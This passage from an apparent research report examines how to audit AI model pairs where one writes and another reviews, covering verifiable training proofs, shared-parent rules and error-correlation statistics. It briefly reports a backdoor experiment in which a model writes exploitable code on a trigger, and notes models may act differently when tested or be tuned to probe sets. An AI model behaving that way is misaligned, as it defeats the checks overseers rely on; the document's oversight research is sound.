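| Cryptographic proof of every step | Each step followed the declared calculation | About 1,000 times the step itself | A cheap form of fine-tuning, up to 13 billion parameters |
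| Cryptographic proof of a test score | The finished model's score on chosen text | About two minutes for the main calculations at 13 billion parameters | Parts of the calculation |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe the first of these methods. The company that trains the model locks its records with cryptographic fingerprints, so it can't change them later. Only then does the auditor pick the steps to replay. If there are N steps, k of them are false and the auditor checks s at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is:

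1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … for s factors]

An auditor who randomly checks ten of 200 steps has a 41% chance of catching at least one false step if ten are false, but only a 5% chance if one is. A 90% chance of catching a single false step would take 180 checks. Concentrating on steps with unusual records often works better. For one type of cheating, this cut the time needed by 49% or 67%, depending on how the company cheated. When the company instead skipped some training updates, the audit could take 38% longer than with random checks because the skipped steps didn't look unusual.

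Replaying a training step exactly is hard because different computers round numbers slightly differently. Gensyn released a model whose training avoids this problem, along with its full dataset and every saved copy of the model. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), anyone can reproduce any of its training steps exactly on ordinary hardware. This shows that developers can make training fully auditable if they plan for it from the start, but Gensyn's model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

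Competing companies might prefer a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, proving a one-month run would take more than 80 years on the same hardware. Secure chips that produce signed records of their own calculations are much faster, but the auditor then has to trust the chip maker.

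In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. Their system proves a finished model's score on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has locked the weights. This prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test or substituting a different model, but it doesn't show what the model was trained on.

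An auditor who could verify both models' training data at full scale could compare the two collections and confirm that they share no documents. No other evidence in an audit could establish this. But verifying that a developer used certain data doesn't show that the data are correct. *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes declared harmful data from its scope, so a developer that trained a model on false claims and declared them would pass.

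### Two models that pass every check

Suppose a tax firm wants model A to draft advice and model B to review it. An auditor gets full access to both developers and applies every check, including some that nobody can yet carry out on models this large. Both models pass, though probably no two leading models would pass today.

| Check | What the auditor finds | What the models could still share |
|---|---|---|
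| Supplier lists and bills of materials | No supplier or component in common | Mistakes common in the professions from which both sets of suppliers recruit |
| Training data summaries | No listed website or dataset in common | Smaller websites, and claims copied from one site to another |
| Weight test | No sign of a common parent | Training text, training methods and weaknesses of the architecture |
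| Tests using answers | No sign of a common parent | Wrong answers that many unrelated models give |
| Verified training data | No document in common | False claims that appear in different documents |

If the tax authority announced the wrong limit for a deduction, model A could have learned the error from accountants' newsletters and model B from newspapers. B would then approve A's wrong advice.

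Both developers may also have chosen their final version by its score on the same benchmark, which would favour versions that repeat any mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. The training records would not reveal this, because neither model trained on the benchmark.

Other common causes appear only when the firm starts using the models. The firm might give both models the same outdated guide to tax law or the same ambiguous instructions. Some tax questions are also hard for models as well as people.

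These causes can make joint failures much more common. In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, one hard input in ten was enough to make two programs fail together about seven times as often as independence predicts. A few widely misunderstood tax rules could do the same to models A and B. If none of the firm's questions involved such rules, the joint failure rate would be far lower, but the audit's findings would be the same.

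### What the rules require of auditors

Current rules for AI audits mostly concern who carries out the evaluation. The EU's AI Act lets developers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models does ask for independent outside evaluators, unless a developer can't find a qualified one.

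AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report an auditor's misconduct. The register could help a company find an auditor and avoid a dishonest one, but it wouldn't require the auditor to find out whether two models make the same mistakes.

The blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes* reviews several American and European frameworks and concludes that all address who should evaluate a system, but none addresses whether an AI evaluator makes the same errors as the system it evaluates. The post is a secondary source, written with the help of AI, but its conclusion fits the EU rules described above. Ghanem found the same gap in the IEEE 1012 standard.

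As the post notes, the US Securities and Exchange Commission bars accounting firms from auditing bookkeeping that they did themselves. The ban applies whether or not a particular accountant has missed errors. A similar rule for AI could bar a model from serving as the independent check on another model with the same parent. For models whose weights are available, an auditor could enforce this with the test that Zhu and colleagues developed. The rule would remove shared parentage as a common cause of errors, but not the other common causes.

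### The case for certifying the process

The best argument for certifying how developers made two models is that a regulator could do it before anyone uses them, while it is still uncertain what mix of questions users will ask. Some of the findings also remain valid if a developer fine-tunes a model again, so the auditor has to check the new training but not the original pre-training. A measured joint failure rate, by contrast, applies only to the versions tested.

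Auditors can also reject a pair because of a danger that ordinary tests would probably miss. Ghanem cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write exploitable code whenever a certain trigger appeared, and it kept doing so after safety training. If two companies fine-tuned this model, both products could inherit the behaviour. A test set without the trigger would not reveal the behaviour, but a weight test could show that both products came from the same model.

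The records would remain useful after deployment. If someone discovered false information in a dataset, companies could quickly identify every model trained on it and stop using those models to check each other. Without records, they would have to wait for each shared error to appear.

A strict veto on shared parents could do harm, though. Suppose a reviewer with the same parent as the writing model misses 2% of other models' mistakes and 6% of the writer's, while the only unrelated reviewer available misses 30% of the writer's. If the writer makes 1,000 mistakes, the related reviewer misses 60 and the unrelated one misses 300, so the veto would leave the user with five times as many undetected mistakes. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the company use the related reviewer but not call it independent.

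Aircraft and nuclear regulators judge how engineers developed a system because they can't measure its rarest failures, and supporters of certification can also cite this as a precedent. But aircraft regulators can check decades of flights to see whether carefully developed systems turned out to be safe, and nobody has a comparable record for pairs of language models. Knowing that two models came from different companies has so far helped researchers little in predicting how often they fail together, and nobody has tested whether a full audit would predict this better. Before regulators could rely on a certificate, someone would have to show that pairs that pass the audit fail together less often than pairs that don't.

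## What can measured error correlation establish?

To learn whether audited pairs fail together less often, someone has to count their joint failures. A company without a certificate for a pair needs the same counts to decide how far to trust the pair. It can count joint failures before release, on a probe set with known answers, and after release, on a sample of real work.

### Testing a reviewer on the writer's own mistakes

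For a pair in which one model writes and the other reviews, Ghanem proposes the *coincident-failure ratio*. It divides the share of the writer's outputs that are flawed and still pass review by the share that independence predicts. The writer's flaw rate appears in both and cancels, which leaves:

ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently

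A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer misses the writer's flaws as often as it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio above 1 means that the two models tend to fail together, and a ratio below 1 means that the reviewer catches this writer's flaws more often than it catches others.

In an example with invented numbers, the writer produces 2,000 programs, 200 of them flawed, and the testers plant another 200 flaws in other programs.

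| Kind of flaw | Writer's own flaws missed | Planted flaws missed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| Access-control errors | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| Both kinds | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 3.0 |

Sixty flawed programs pass review, or 3% of the writer's output. If errors were independent, the expected rate would be 10% × 15% = 1.5%, so the ratio of observed to expected is 2. But the excess comes entirely from access-control errors, which is why Ghanem recommends reporting a separate ratio, with an interval, for each kind of flaw. The interval for memory errors is so wide that the reviewer might actually miss the writer's memory errors twice as often as planted ones.

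The probe set also needs some flawless programs. Without them, a reviewer that rejects everything would look perfect.

The ratio doesn't measure the risk to the user, since a reviewer that misses 40% of the writer's flaws and 40% of planted ones still has a ratio of 1. The ratio also depends on who plants the flaws and how. If the planted flaws are cruder than natural ones, any reviewer will miss fewer of them, and the ratio will exceed 1 even for a reviewer unrelated to the writer. Testers can check for this by giving the same items to several unrelated reviewers. If their ratios are also near 2, the planted flaws are probably too easy to find.

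Ghanem describes how to run such a test but reports no measured ratios, and leaves each company to decide what ratio is acceptable. Ghanem also warns that anyone who learns the items in a probe set can tune a model to them, so testers should keep them secret and replace them regularly.

### How many items does φ need?

When two models answer the same questions, testers can calculate φ, the correlation between the models' errors. The standard error of a measured φ is about 1/√n for n questions, or 0.03 for 1,000 questions. That is precise enough to be useful if both models fail often.

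Kohli's study is an example. The nine models were each wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. Resampling the items gave a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the effective number of models, which corresponds to an average φ between about 0.36 and 0.42. The estimate had already settled by about 200 items. (The interval covers only the choice of items. A different set of nine models could give a different result.)

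The same 1,000 items say much less about reliable models:

| Each model is wrong on | Joint failures expected if independent | If φ = 0.1 | If φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 111 | 174 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 46 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If two models are each wrong on 1% of items, a φ of 0.1 means that they fail together about 11 times as often as independent models would. Even so, a test of 1,000 items has a one-in-three chance of showing no joint failures. A single joint failure moves the measured φ from about −0.01 to 0.09, so the testers would be drawing a conclusion from one item. If they see no joint failures, they can use the 3/n bound, which limits the joint failure rate but can't show independence.

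Some studies report the statistical significance of the overlap in failures, which is easy to mistake for its strength. Nogueira and colleagues count the tests that two programs both fail, subtract the number expected by chance, and divide by the standard deviation. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and they conclude that failures become more aligned on edge cases. This score equals φ × √(T − 1), where φ is the correlation between the programs' failures and T is the number of tests, so part of the increase arose because each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The scores correspond to a φ of roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases, so the correlation rose by about an eighth while the score rose by two-thirds.

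### Should shared difficulty be subtracted?

In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, two programs had a φ of 0.39 because one input in ten was hard for both. φ is zero among the hard inputs alone and among the easy ones alone. Researchers disagree about whether 0.39 or zero describes the pair.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question:

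P(model j is right on question i) = F(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and F turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predictions from the actual results and calculated how the remaining differences correlated between models. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounts for tempting wrong options. Most of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

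This doesn't prove that the models fail independently, because the method uses the same models' answers to determine which questions are hard. If every model has learned the same false claim about a tax rule, they will all get a question about that rule wrong. The method will then classify the question as hard, and the shared error will disappear from the results.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the analysis included only the random forests, their errors looked almost uncorrelated. Adding other kinds of models made the correlation visible. The same thing happened when they analyzed only OpenAI's language models and then added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough adjustment can explain away any correlation.

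Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the earlier study by Kim and colleagues, who had already acknowledged that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to being right.

Kohli came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The panel of nine models was right on 72% of items, while independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into finer levels of difficulty.

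Much of the conflict probably comes from how each study defines difficulty. Kohli uses disagreement among people, and Jo and colleagues use failures among models. A question that people find easy but every model gets wrong is a shared error by Kohli's definition and a hard question by Jo and colleagues' definition. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares a model's answers to the same questions in different languages, has a similar problem. Shared wrong answers are concentrated on hard questions, but adjusting for difficulty also removes part of the signal that the paper tests.

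For someone who relies on the pair, the unadjusted figure is the right one, since a joint failure does the same damage whatever caused it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, provide a clear demonstration. They asked 15 open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities, using teams of up to thirty copies of the same model, and split each error into three parts:

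error = the model's overall bias + its average extra error on this question + the random error of this answer

The random errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03), so the copies were independent by the adjusted standard. But the error common to all copies on a question made up about 91% of the variation. If the true answer is 1 million and a model's answers scatter around 10 million, the average of thirty answers will vary less but still be close to 10 million. Teams of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had also been centred on the correct value for each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

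Error correlation adjusted for question difficulty still helps a designer decide what to change. If difficulty explains all of the similarity between two models' errors, replacing one of the models may not help, and it may be better to send the hard questions to a person. If some correlation remains after the adjustment, replacing one of the models is worth trying.

### Correlations that the test creates

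Some measured correlations come from how the researchers ran the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Other researchers might interpret such a group as a gap in the models' knowledge.

Ali first had single models answer the same questions up to 100 times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between these passes, so it can't make two questions succeed on some passes and fail on others. In twelve runs where each answer had its own random numbers, Ali found no such groups. They appeared in all three runs where the questions in a pass had something in common:

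- In one run, all the questions in a pass had the same *random seed*, the number from which software generates its random choices. A draw that favoured the letter "B" on one question favoured it on others too.
- In two runs, all the questions in a pass came after the same five worked examples. One model, Llama-3-8B, tended to copy the answer letters in those examples.

Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern came from preferences for particular answer letters. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern stayed with the letters rather than the questions.

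Ali studied correlations between questions, but a preference for a particular answer letter can also make two models look more alike. Suppose each of two models knows the answers to 60% of 1,000 four-option questions, with no connection between what they know, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. If both guess at random when they don't know, each is wrong on 300 questions and both are wrong on 90, so φ is 0. If both always guess "A", each is still wrong on 300, but both are wrong on 120 and φ is 0.14. They also give the same wrong answer on all 120, compared with about 30 when they guess at random. This effect would not occur if a firm had the models write reports, because reports have no lettered options.

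To correct for this, Ali asks each question four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time, and counts a model as right only if it is right all four times. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing. In the example, φ returns to 0. In Ali's data, only a marginal pattern remained, which seemed to depend on Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-duplicate models (one pair was Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). The failures that near-duplicates share are real, but including several near-duplicates in a panel raises its average φ.

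Mixing prompts can also have a large effect on the measured correlation. Some of Fortuna and Bertalanič's runs used an older version of the instructions. Before the researchers allowed for differences between runs, the random errors of two copies appeared to have a correlation of up to 0.65. Afterwards, the correlation was close to zero.

These artefacts don't explain every published correlation. Kohli repeated the main test with reworded instructions, with the labels in reverse order and with more randomness in the answers, and the effective number of models stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, which means their errors became more alike.

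#### Faulty answer keys and unreadable answers

As in the earlier benchmark example, a faulty answer key can make independent models look correlated, and fewer faulty items are needed to do this when the models are more accurate. If two models each fail independently on 1% of 1,000 items, five items that both answer correctly but that are scored as wrong produce a φ of 0.33.

Testers should therefore have an expert recheck every item that both models seem to fail. They should also recheck a random sample of the items that both seem to get right, in case the answer key contains the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of their items as possibly mislabelled. Removing those items changed the models' common error by only about 5%, so bad labels were not the main cause of that error.

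The marking software can add errors of its own. Ali's program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a single clear answer in it. Only 1.3% of the 24 models' replies failed in this way, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions.

### Measuring a pair in real use

A probe set only approximates the questions that users will ask. After release, a company can instead have experts check a random sample of real work. The sample must include answers that both models accepted, since those contain the errors that the pair missed.

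Suppose a pair of models approves 10,000 answers in a month. Experts check 500 of them and find that 10 are wrong. The error rate among approved answers is about 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0% to 3.6%. The pair therefore probably approved between about 100 and 360 wrong answers that month.

A company could avoid this expense by estimating the missed errors from the ones that the models found, but the estimate can be far too low. Biologists use a similar method, *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. In Song's experiment, the writing model found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 of the same ones, which gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The two models found 85 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about 17, but they missed 65. The method assumes that the models find errors independently, so it is least reliable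 for strongly correlated pairs, which most need checking.

Companies have other ways to find errors that both models missed:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planting flaws in real work | Whether the reviewer still catches known kinds of flaw | Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones, and someone must remove them afterwards |
| Waiting for outcomes | Errors that experts also overlooked | The result may arrive after the company has replaced the models |
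| Using tasks that software can check | Exact error counts at low cost | Errors on these tasks may differ from errors in advice or reports |
| Repeating the probe set | Changes after an update | It covers only the kinds of flaw that the testers chose |
| Collecting incident reports | Joint failures that nobody thought to test for | People can't report errors they don't notice, and reports alone don't give a rate |

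Planted flaws and tasks that software can check give quick results, so a company can use them after every update. Real-world outcomes take longer but can reveal experts' mistakes. For example, a tax authority might reject a deduction a year after both models and a human checker accepted it. Incident reports are most useful for deciding what to add to the next probe set.

Ghanem recommends measuring a pair again whenever either model, its vendor or its fine-tuning changes. This can be a lot of work. If a company uses five models and any of them may review any other, there are 20 combinations of writer and reviewer, and updating one model means measuring eight of them again.

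### When people can't judge the answers

All these measurements need someone or something to decide which answers are right. As models become more capable than the people who check them, those people will accept more of the models' convincing mistakes. The measured φ may then fall because the checkers miss more of the shared errors.

Using other models to write the answer key makes this worse. Kohli avoided a newer version of the RewardBench test because some of its correct answers came from agreement between models such as GPT-4o and Claude.

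Having the models discuss the question doesn't supply the missing answer either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič showed copies of a model each other's estimates and had them revise their own, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. An observer without the correct answers would see much stronger agreement and might mistake it for greater accuracy.

In mathematics and some programming tasks, testers can count joint failures even on very hard problems, because software can check the answers. A proof assistant, for example, can check a proof that no available expert can follow. Applying the result to legal or medical advice would still be a guess.

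### Rare inputs and changing conditions

Even with a perfect answer key, φ is an average over all inputs, so it can be low even when both models often fail on the inputs that matter most. Suppose a pair handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are unusually large. Each model makes mistakes on 5% of ordinary payments, independently of the other, but both fail on half of the large ones. The overall φ is about 0.01, so the pair looks independent, although both models fail on 50 of the 100 payments that could do the most damage. A random sample of 1,000 payments would include one large payment on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none.

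More complex statistics don't necessarily solve this. Ali's test checks for patterns across all the questions at once, and in simulations it missed a cluster of nine related questions at least three-quarters of the time. Testing the important inputs separately is better, for example by giving the pair 300 large payments, but this works only if someone already knows which kinds of input to worry about.

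Inputs also change over time. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* defines error correlation for a future input, which is what a user cares about, but estimates it from stored test data, as every such study must. If both models learned the old tax rules, a new tax law could suddenly make a group of questions hard for both. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

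*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* comes from researchers in the insurance industry, who have to consider another kind of joint failure. If several hospitals calculate drug doses with models trained on the same public data, many patients could receive the wrong dose at once. Each hospital could monitor its own model carefully and still see only a few errors. Someone would have to combine the hospitals' incident reports to notice that the errors were all the same.
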